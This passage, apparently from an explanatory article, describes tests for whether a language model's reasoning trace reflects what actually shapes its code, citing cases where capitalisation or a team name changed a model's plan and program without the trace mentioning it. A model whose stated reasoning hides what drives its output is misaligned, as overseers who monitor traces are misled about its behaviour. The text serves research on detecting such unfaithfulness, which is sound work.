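The fourth test can reveal influences that the other three miss. In a scheduling task from *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, a small Qwen model planned and coded a solution using a priority queue, which keeps the most urgent item first. When the researchers irregularly changed the capitalisation of the task description, the model instead planned and coded a simulation of time passing. Each plan resembled its program, but neither mentioned capitalisation. Two responses could differ by chance, so a developer would need to run each version of the prompt many times.

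If an altered detail does change the program, another test can show whether the detail's influence passes through the trace. *Thought Branches* took traces that models had written after seeing a hint and attached them to the same questions without the hint. A developer could similarly take a trace written for a prompt with a team name, remove the name from the prompt, and leave the trace unchanged. If the program stays the same, the name probably influences it through the trace, even if the trace never mentions the name. If the program changes, the name was affecting the code through something other than the words of the trace.

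Outside researchers can't run all of these tests on every model. Napa and colleagues excluded leading commercial models because their developers don't let users supply an edited trace for the model to continue. Outsiders can still alter prompts and score post-hoc traces for those models, but only the developer can swap in a different plan and test whether the program follows it.
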